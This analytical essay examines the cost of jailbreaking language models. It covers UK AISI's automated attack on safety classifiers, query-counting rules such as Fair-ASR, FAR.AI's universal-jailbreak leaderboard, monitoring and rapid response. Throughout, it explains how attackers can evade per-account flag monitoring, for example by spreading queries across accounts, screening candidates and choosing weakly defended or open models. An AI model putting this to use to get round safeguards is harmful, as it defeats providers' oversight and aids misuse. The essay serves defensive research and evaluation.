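| Share of queries flagged | Flags in 660,000 queries | Accounts closed at three flags each | Accounts closed at ten flags each |
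|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,600 | 2,200 | 660 |
| 10% | 66,000 | 22,000 | 6,600 |
| 50% | 330,000 | 110,000 | 33,000 |

An operation as large as the alleged distillation campaigns, with their roughly 24,000 accounts, could carry out the attack in most of the cases in the table, but one person with a few email addresses could do so in almost none of them. The flag rate was probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, because an attacker would learn very little from each input if the classifier passed 99% of them.

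Unless OpenAI acted before its usual seven-day warning period ended, an attacker sending one query a second could make 604,800 queries in that time, enough for three-quarters of the search against OpenAI's classifier.

### A weak classifier or a conspicuous search?

The study may be bad news for any defence that examines interactions one at a time. The best commercial classifiers had resisted thousands of hours of human effort, but an automated attack got past them for the price of a cheap phone. AISI says the attack is a general method rather than a single trick that a company can patch, so better classifiers alone may not stop it.

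But the same search is very easy to notice. The malware analyst in the earlier example triggered ten flags a day. If a classifier flagged 10% of an automated search running at one query a second, the account would trigger 8,640 a day. A provider could set a threshold high enough to spare any honest customer and still catch that account within minutes. If the attacker spread the queries over thousands of accounts, the provider would have to link the accounts, which is harder, but all the queries would belong to the same search.

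AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, such as bans for repeated flags. It also favours combining immediate checks with later analysis, and accepting that some individual interactions will get through. Even if a long search gets past a classifier, the flags it triggers can reveal the attack.

The recommendation is sensible, but the study supports it only indirectly. AISI showed that the attack produces many flags. It did not run a monitor on the traffic, so the study did not measure how soon a monitor would detect the attack or how many innocent customers it would flag. Detecting the attack early is especially important because an attacker who completes the search can use the result from a new account with no previous flags.

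Anthropic's position on monitoring has shifted. In 2025, it suggested watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigating them. A year later, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which means running slower, more powerful classifiers over recorded traffic to find jailbreaks in use. It had not found this monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". Offline monitoring differs from counting an account's flags, and Anthropic still bans accounts. But it is close to the later analysis that AISI's team recommends, and Anthropic already knew about the attack, since AISI had told both companies at least six weeks before publication. Anthropic redacted parts of its list of safeguards, so it may have other monitoring that it prefers not to describe.

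Monitoring also depends on the provider keeping records of flagged traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a serious lapse on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic there. A search like AISI's would have received no useful feedback from the classifiers on those platforms, because they weren't blocking anything. Anthropic's later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. But for eleven months, a company with unusually detailed safeguards lacked the records it would have needed to detect a pattern on those platforms.

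### Mitigations since February

Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack with AISI and developed measures against it. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggested three things that might help:

- using probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text;
- training classifiers on examples of successful attacks of this kind;
- choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request, even if each is vulnerable on its own.

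All three are tentative, and Anthropic's findings came without figures for how many more queries an attacker would need.

Anthropic had already built a system with probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in January, and AISI was among the outside groups that red-teamed versions of it. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, which evaluates the prompt and the answer together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

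That is a better record than the original classifiers had, but 198,000 attempts is less than a third of the queries in AISI's search against Anthropic. The original classifiers also looked strong after 300,000 chats. Human testing, however skilled, can't establish how well a defence would withstand an automated attack of 660,000 queries.

There is still no published evidence on the mitigations. By late November 2026, UK AISI had listed no follow-up test of them among its red-team posts. The version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML again calls for batch-level monitoring, but its abstract reports no trial of it and no longer mentions GPT-5.

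The closest thing to a later test involved a different attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final ones worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

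## 2026: comparing attacks under the same query budget

Three research teams have published different figures for the number of queries needed by PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to get past another. Chao and colleagues, who designed it, wrote in 2023 that it often takes fewer than twenty. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) put the average at 35.3, and He and colleagues measured 47.8 in August 2026. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted, so the increase is weak evidence that models have become much harder to attack.

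| Source | Figure for PAIR | Includes attacker calls? | Includes failed requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | often under 20 | no | no |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 35.3 | yes | no |
| He and colleagues | 47.8 | no | yes, as 100 calls each |

### Three counting rules

Kulshreshtha and colleagues counted calls to the target and attacker models, but not the judge, for each successful jailbreak. PAIR makes one attacker call for every prompt it sends, so about half of its 35.3 calls, or roughly 18, would have reached the target. The combined count is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort, but a provider would see only the target calls. It also favors the paper's own attack, which uses no separate attacker model and averages 7.9 calls. PAIR takes about 4.5 times as many calls by this count, but only a little over twice as many when attacker calls are excluded.

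Failed requests make a bigger difference. Suppose an attack tries ten requests, succeeds on five at the second call, and fails on the other five after the full budget of 100 calls. The mean over the successes is 2 calls, which measures how quickly the attack works when it succeeds. The average number of target calls, which counts each failure at the full budget, is (5 × 2 + 5 × 100)/10 = 51, and this is how much traffic the provider receives per request.

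It is possible to convert one figure into the other. If a share S of requests succeeds, after m calls on average, and the budget is B, then

average target calls = S × m + (1 − S) × B.

In the test that produced the 47.8 average, PAIR succeeded on 60.8% of requests with a budget of 100. The failures contribute 39.2 calls to that average, so m is about 14. The same calculation gives 15 to 17 for three other versions of the test, which used different requests or a different helper model. The 2026 average would therefore also have been below twenty queries under the 2023 rule.

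If each failure is counted as the full budget of 90 calls, Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench results average about 64 target calls across the seven models they attacked. This is more than 47.8, so the published figures are not evidence that PAIR became less efficient between 2023 and 2026.

After these corrections, all three teams' figures are between 10 and 20 target calls per success on the easier models. The agreement is partly luck, since the teams used different targets, requests, judges and helper models. Even within one paper, Chao and colleagues report 10.0 queries per success in one part and 13.0 in another for the same helper model and target.

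An average that includes failures depends on the budget. In the ten-request example, the same attack would average 501 calls with a budget of 1,000 and 11 calls with a budget of 20. Two such averages are comparable only if the budgets match.

### The Fair-ASR tests

In Fair-ASR, a protocol designed by He et al., every attack gets the same number of target calls per request. The evaluator reports ASR@B, the success rate within B calls, for every B up to that limit.

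Refusals, blocked responses and failed generations all count against the query budget, as do the practice queries that some attacks send to the target before starting on the actual request.

The team compared 11 attacks:

- three sets of fixed templates written by people, with five to eight templates each;
- Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request;
- seven attacks that use a helper model, including PAIR and TAP, the attack that extends PAIR by branching and discarding weak prompts.

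The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Each attack could query the target up to 100 times per request, with 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 4 classified each answer as a success or failure. All seven attacks that used a helper model used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B, and the team then repeated those tests with Mistral 7B.

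This design removes several differences that make older studies hard to compare. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o within 100 calls, close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues found with the same number of samples in 2024, which suggests that the design works.

However, equal budgets do not guarantee that each attack ran at its best. The team appears to have run PAIR as a single chain of up to 100 revisions. Since PAIR tends to repeat itself in long chains, its results at large budgets may be too low.

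A few of the published averages also contradict the protocol's definition. With Mistral as the helper, TAP failed on 29% of JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o. Those failures alone should bring the average to at least 29 calls, but the published figure is 18.1. The PAIR averages quoted above do not have this problem.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

On HarmBench requests to the smaller Llama 3.1, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Two studies with these budgets would therefore rank the attacks differently, even though both measured correctly.

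The lead at 100 calls is only nine of the 200 requests, so it is weaker evidence than TAP's early lead of 34. The automated judge's mistakes may also explain some of Best-of-N's late gains. But the same pattern appears in the JailbreakBench results, averaged over all five targets. The table shows five of the attacks.

| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@30 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
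| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which combines rewriting by a helper model with fixed scenarios, leads at every budget, but the order below it changes with the budget. TAP and Best-of-N are level at 30 calls. Among the eight attacks that don't rely purely on templates, PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Its fall from third to sixth is consistent with its long chain starting to repeat itself.

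He and colleagues checked how much the curves depend on the particular requests in the test set by redrawing the set at random 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shapes, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets, so a small lead at one budget is weak evidence that an attack is better.

In this test, fixed templates that anyone could copy worked better than many of the more elaborate methods for rewriting prompts. On the smaller Llama 3.1, a single template from a set called CodeAttack broke 62% of HarmBench requests with one call each. PAIR and Best-of-N had lower success rates even after ten calls. All eight CodeAttack templates together broke an average of 90.7% of requests over the five targets, compared with 60.8% for PAIR with up to 100 calls.

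The advantage did not carry over to newer closed models. In a second test, the eight templates together succeeded on 33% of JailbreakBench requests to GPT-5 and 11% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP, with 20 calls, reached 50%, 12% and 43%, and the team's own attack did better than either. The second test's stricter judging, which counted only GPT-4o's highest score as a success, explains little of the drop in the templates' success rates. On the two gpt-oss models, where the templates and requests stayed the same, changing the judge lowered those rates only from 89% to 86% and from 82% to 76%.

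The templates date from 2024, so their success rate at one call is partly a measure of how recently the developer updated the target.

### Trading target calls for attacker calls

An attack can often make fewer calls to the target by doing more work on the attacker's side. The next table gives the smallest query budget at which each of four attacks succeeded on 60% and 90% of JailbreakBench requests against the smaller Llama 3.1 model. It also gives the average number of attacker calls per request.

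| Attack | 60% of requests: target budget / attacker calls | 90% of requests: target budget / attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 / 17.5 | 4 / 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 / 16.6 | 89 / 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 / 7.5 | 82 / 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 / 7.1 | not reached within 100 |

In each cell, the target budget is a maximum, while the number of attacker calls is an average that includes requests on which the attack stopped early. PAIR can therefore have a target budget of 13 and an average of 7.1 attacker calls, even though it makes one attacker call per target call.

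ReNeLLM needs so few target calls because it checks its prompts before sending them. If a rewritten prompt fails a separate filter model's check, the helper model writes another, up to ten times. A provider would receive one query for 17 calls the attacker made to its own model. PAIR sends every draft to the target and uses less than half as many attacker calls.

Neither attack is more efficient in general. ReNeLLM, which makes more attacker calls in exchange for fewer target queries, suits someone running a small open model on their own computer, because those calls cost little and no provider can ban the user for making too many. An evaluator with free access to the target and a limited computing budget might prefer PAIR.

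### What changes when only the attempts change

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues show how easily changing the number of attempts can reverse a result. They compared two attacks on Vicuna, using 50 harmful requests and a language model as the judge. One attack, DeepInception, wraps a request in a fixed fictional story, and the other rewrites the request repeatedly.

| Attack | Original settings | Revised settings |
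|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one answer) | 66% (up to five answers) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches, up to 25 answers) | 16% (one search, up to five answers) |

The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 under the revised ones. The experiment can't show how much of this reversal came from the number of answers, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one. The team ran each version once and does not claim statistical significance.

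The revised settings are also less equal than they look, because the rewriting attack uses the target model itself to revise prompts and check for refusals. On a hosted service, the provider would receive those calls too, and Fair-ASR's rules would count them against the budget. A limit of five answers could therefore allow many more than five queries.

The same study suggests comparing an attack with sending the unchanged request the same number of times, which most attack papers don't do. When the team sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 once, unchanged, none succeeded. When they collected 100 answers to each, the same language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes, and one author, reading the answers informally, counted about 42%. So an attack that succeeded on 40% of requests to this model within 100 calls might be no better than sending each request unchanged 100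 times.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each unmodified request both once and with as many responses as the attack gets. In their main test, PAIR got up to nine responses per request and succeeded on 8% of requests to Llama 2 under that judge. That 8% should be compared with the success rate from sending each unmodified request nine times, rather than the 0% from sending it once.

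### Counting computation instead

Attacks that make the same number of calls can require very different amounts of computation, because one call may involve a short sentence and another a long conversation. Xu and colleagues instead measured elapsed time and the total input and output tokens of the target and any helper models during an attack on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
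| CodeAttack (one of the template sets above) | 889 | 15 |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 |

PAIR used more than twice as many tokens as Best-of-N but finished slightly sooner. ReNeLLM used about a thirteenth of PAIR's tokens in this test, although in He and colleagues' test it made more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR to break 60% of requests. The two tests had different set-ups, but PAIR's design probably explains part of the discrepancy, since its helper model processes the whole attack history again before each revision.

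Very different attacks can also be compared on one scale by estimating the computation they use. Two 2026 proposals described by He and colleagues, one from Ehghaghi and colleagues and one from Wang and colleagues, add up the floating-point operations (basic calculations) performed by the target, the helper model, the judge and any gradient search. For a string found by GCG, the gradient-based search on open models, Fair-ASR counts only the calls that deliver the finished string, whereas a total of operations would also include the work of testing 256,000 candidates locally.

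Outsiders can only estimate the total computation used by an attack on a closed model, because they don't know the model's size. Which of two attacks appears to use less can depend on that estimate. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it processes. Suppose attack A makes 20 target calls and uses no helper, while attack B makes 5 target calls and 60 calls to a helper with 7 billion parameters, and all calls are equally long. If the target has P billion parameters, the computation is proportional to 20P for A and to 5P + 420 for B, so A uses less computation than B only if the target has fewer than 28 billion parameters.

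The comparison is much simpler from the provider's side, because B sends a quarter as many queries whatever the size of the target. He et al. object to using total computation to compare attacks in general, because two attacks with the same total may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider.

The team acknowledges that target calls are also an incomplete measure. They exclude prices, prompt length and the labour of writing templates by hand, and Fair-ASR does not yet cover attacks that work through a conversation.

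### Flagged queries as a separate cost

None of these measures counts how many queries the provider flags as attempted attacks. Fair-ASR counts a target call the same way whether or not it is flagged. But providers close accounts because of flags, so three queries that look like attacks may put an account at more risk than a hundred ordinary ones.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr made this case in 2023 for attacks on image classifiers. They argued that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for attacks on systems built to catch harmful material, because only queries that the system recognises as bad can lead to throttling or suspension. They also showed that reducing flagged queries can increase the total, so an attack that looks inefficient by the usual count may be more practical.

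The two counts can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Suppose attack A needs 20 queries, of which the provider flags 10, and attack B needs 60, of which it flags one. If the provider closes an account at the third flag, A loses three accounts and finishes on its fourth, while B needs only one. At one cent per query and $5 per new account, A costs $20.20 and B costs $5.60, although Fair-ASR would rank A as three times more efficient.

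In one additional test, He and colleagues did record something close to flags. They ran three versions of their own attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 100 requests and up to 20 calls each, and counted the calls that came back with a marker showing that a content filter had stopped them. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Version | Requests broken | Target calls | Share blocked | Target calls per success | Blocked calls per success |
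|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 1,198 | 15.1% | 21 | 3.2 |
| Second | 38 | 1,527 | 29.3% | 40 | 11.8 |
| Third | 46 | 1,580 | 40.4% | 34 | 13.9 |

The third version needs fewer calls per success than the second but has more blocked calls. The first and third differ by about a third in total calls, but by much more in blocked calls. If every block counted as a flag and the provider closed accounts at three flags, the first would have used up about 60 accounts and the third about 213.

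A count of blocked queries is only a lower limit on the number a provider has flagged, because a provider can flag a query and still answer it without an outside researcher knowing. Even that count is unavailable for most of the Fair-ASR results, because four of the five targets in the main comparison are open-weight models, which a researcher can run without a provider's filters or an account that could be suspended.

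Researchers could partly fill the gap by running a public classifier over the prompts they have already logged and reporting how many it flags at each query budget. The results would apply only to that classifier, and a commercial provider's system might react quite differently. The counts would still distinguish an attack that sends twenty suspicious prompts from one that sends twenty ordinary-looking ones, which ASR@20 cannot do.

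## 2026: what it costs to find an attack that can be reused

The measures in the last section charge an attack for each request separately. That suits PAIR, which starts again for every request, but a universal jailbreak keeps working once someone has found it. Finding one may take thousands of queries, many of them blocked, while using it takes one query per request. If a search takes S queries and people use the result n times, each use costs

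S/n + 1 queries.

A 10,000-query search adds 1,000 queries per use if the attack is used ten times, and one query per use if it is used 10,000 times. PAIR averages 58 queries per request against GPT-4, so it would take fewer total queries than a universal jailbreak found by that search for the first 175 requests. UK AISI's search took 660,000 queries, so its total would fall below PAIR's only after about 11,600 requests.

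The person who searches for a jailbreak bears almost all the risk of a ban. With one query in ten flagged and a limit of three flags per account, as in earlier examples, a search of 10,000 queries uses up about 333 accounts. Someone who gets the finished jailbreak from a forum needs one account and one query. That query is also less likely to be flagged than the search queries were, because the search discarded the versions the classifier blocked.

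Someone still has to pay for the search up front, without knowing whether it will succeed. A person with five questions gains little from a jailbreak that could be reused 10,000 times unless other people share the cost of finding it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimated what it costs to find a reusable attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tested all 1,500 on the main models of four companies.

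Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 540,000 queries per model. The team therefore tested in three stages, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats:

1. Each attack tried eight requests in each of the five domains. It continued in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The surviving attacks tried 24 other requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
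3. The remaining attacks tried all 72 of the domain's requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
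| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first stage of the random search took at least 40,000 queries per model, or about 630 for each universal jailbreak on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini. When the expert chose, it took 52 queries per universal jailbreak on Grok and 87 on Gemini. The later stages added as many as 96 queries for each domain in which an attack survived, so confirming one of the expert's jailbreaks could take more queries than finding it.

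Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert had learned what works from earlier attempts, and the 52 queries don't include the ones used in those attempts.

The dollar figures depend on the method. The $58 and $278 are simple averages of spending per jailbreak found. The team also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain, allowing for many successful attacks being near-duplicates. This estimate is $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber on Grok, apparently using the simple average, while the second method gives $206.

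The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested on Grok. The full report contradicts this, since neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and most of the randomly found jailbreaks worked in only one domain.

Screening accounts for much of the low cost. Without the quick test on eight requests, the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak on Gemini rises from $307 to $3,300, because the attacker would have to test every weak candidate about a hundred times.

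All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the cost of replacing closed accounts. The team does not say in its methodology whether the providers could ban the testers. At the same flag rate and limit as before, the 630 queries for a jailbreak on Grok would use up 21 accounts. Replacing them at $5 each would cost $105, more than the queries.

### What it means to find nothing

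The search found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or Sol, but that only limits how common such jailbreaks can be among the random combinations. If a share p of them works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes.

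The building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, so even 300,000 of them could work and still be consistent with the result. The expert's 500 failures suggest the true number is lower, but the formula can't include them because the expert didn't choose those combinations at random.

Timm and colleagues derive the $14,200 from this limit. It is a lower limit on the average cost, although they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100. The $14,200 figure is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology and does not change when the attacker skips the screening, so it is a poor guide to the cost of breaking Fable 5 or Sol in particular.

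The automated judge may have missed some successes, since it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human reviewers. If it missed the same share for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. This is less of a concern for the counts of zero, because reviewers who read 200 randomly chosen responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 confirmed no jailbreaks.

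A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, a category that includes UK AISI's attack. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, other researchers did find a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

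The results are also for models from July. FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them, but in November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the original figures. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but the July test can't show whether this is true.

### Shortening an attack's useful life

A provider can make the search for a jailbreak less worthwhile by blocking the jailbreak before people have used it much. If a search took 10,000 queries and the provider blocks the jailbreak after 20 uses, the search took 500 queries per use.

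*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how many examples of a jailbreak a provider would need to defend against it. The team assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer, even if only after sending it. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the team retrained a safety classifier on them.

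Averaged over three target models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. For altered versions not used in its training, the reduction was more than 15-fold. A text-pattern filter also worked well on the original kinds, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

The retrained classifier blocked hardly any more harmless queries than before, partly because its training data included harmless queries from the collection the team used to test it. A provider might therefore see more false alarms from customers whose queries look different.

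The gap between 240 and 15 matters because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will probably alter it before starting a new search. The idea behind a jailbreak can evidently still work after a particular prompt is blocked. FAR.AI's team similarly rewrote public jailbreaks before testing them, expecting providers to have blocked the exact wording.

In June 2026, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, AI Frontiers reports. According to F5, a security company, the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests, but acknowledged that it also flagged some legitimate coding requests. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier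 blocks altered versions.

Rapid response also depends on the provider noticing uses of the jailbreak. Suppose the provider has a 1% chance of recognising each successful use, independently of the others, and blocks the jailbreak as soon as it recognises one. An attacker who keeps the jailbreak private and uses it ten times has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If forum members share it and try to use it 1,000 times, the chance that every use goes unnoticed is about 1 in 23,000. On average, the provider would notice on the 100th use, which limits how many uses the searchers can spread their costs over.

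This should work well against jailbreaks that circulate widely. It protects much less against one determined person who needs ten answers, which may be too many to allow on the most dangerous subjects.

Providers can also pay people to report jailbreaks before anyone misuses them. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A reward gives the finder a reason to report a jailbreak instead of publishing or selling it, but it does not make jailbreaks harder to find and is unlikely to persuade someone who wants the harmful answers.

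A company that learns of a jailbreak can warn its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts ranked information and incident sharing among the ten most important tasks in AI security. But they gave it a cost-effectiveness score of only 0.08, compared with 1.74 for developing ways to audit AI companies and systems, which they considered about equally important. Sharing may be difficult partly because a useful warning has to describe the jailbreak, and every additional recipient could leak it.

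### Moving to another model

An attacker who cannot break one model can try another. If several models could give the same help, the cost that matters is the lowest among them:

cost to the attacker = min(c_1, c_2, …, c_m),

where c_j is the cost of finding a jailbreak on model j. By FAR.AI's figures, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would leave this minimum at $58, because the attacker would use Grok. The attacker would also start with a clean record, since the second company does not normally see the flags that the first has collected.

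The minimum has to be calculated separately for each kind of harm. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains. A developer can evidently block universal jailbreaks in one subject while leaving others vulnerable. Someone using FAR.AI's method to seek help with a biological weapon would have found no universal jailbreak on any of the four main models.

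That person might turn to an open-weight model, where no provider sees the search. The developer also cannot make people install a safer version, so a jailbreak keeps working indefinitely on a downloaded copy. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of its harmful requests, and then to answer them so that the team could build a scoring guide. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. The team did not check whether the answers it collected from the tested models were accurate, so its work is better evidence that open models will answer than that their answers would help an attacker.

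The strongest argument for still protecting the leading models is that a weaker model may not be an adequate substitute. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Fable 5. It aims to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but considers a vulnerability less risky if those models can find it. Security workers benefit from this more permissive treatment. But the boundary depends on what competitors release and moves whenever an open model improves.

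### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, published a draft system for rating cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Two measure severity: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and how many kinds of task it works on. The other two measure likelihood, separating the effort needed to find a jailbreak from the effort needed to use it.

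| Score | Ease of discovery | Ease of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes very heavy spending on tokens, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | an expert has to steer the model throughout |
| 3 | anyone can look it up and use it | a novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |

Under these definitions, a jailbreak that took a laboratory months to find could score 0 for discovery and 3 for deployment. If someone then posted it online, its discovery score would rise to 3, although the prompt had not changed. A developer who knows both scores can see that a leak would be serious and prepare a fix before one happens.

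Anthropic had proposed a similar system in July. Its draft measures how easily an attacker who already has the "recipe" could use the jailbreak. It scores discoverability at zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so a well-run reporting programme can lower a jailbreak's rating before the developer fixes it.

Not every system for rating jailbreaks counts the queries needed to find them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak up to ten points according to how many companies and models it affects, how many subjects it works on and how good the answers are. A jailbreak that took a million queries to find can therefore score the same as one that took ten. 0DIN gives extra weight to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which is useful for deciding whom to warn.

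The Forum invited comments on its draft until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will also test the draft on different jailbreaks. Until it does, nobody knows whether two companies would give the same jailbreak the same score.

It is also unclear how to combine the two likelihood scores. If the Forum adds them, a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use (0 + 3) gets the same total as one that is easy to find but needs an expert (3 + 0). Publicity could make the first a problem for thousands of people overnight, but would do much less to spread the second. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because both jailbreaks would get zero.

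The discovery score may also be hard to apply to automated searches. UK AISI's queries were cheap, which suggests a higher score, but the search also required exempt accounts and months of skilled work, which suggest a lower one. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the scale does not count the flags a search would trigger or the accounts it would use up, so it cannot distinguish a search that triggers few flags from one that a provider would stop on the first day.

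A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores zero for capability gain, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because another company has released a model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers can do just as much harm as before.
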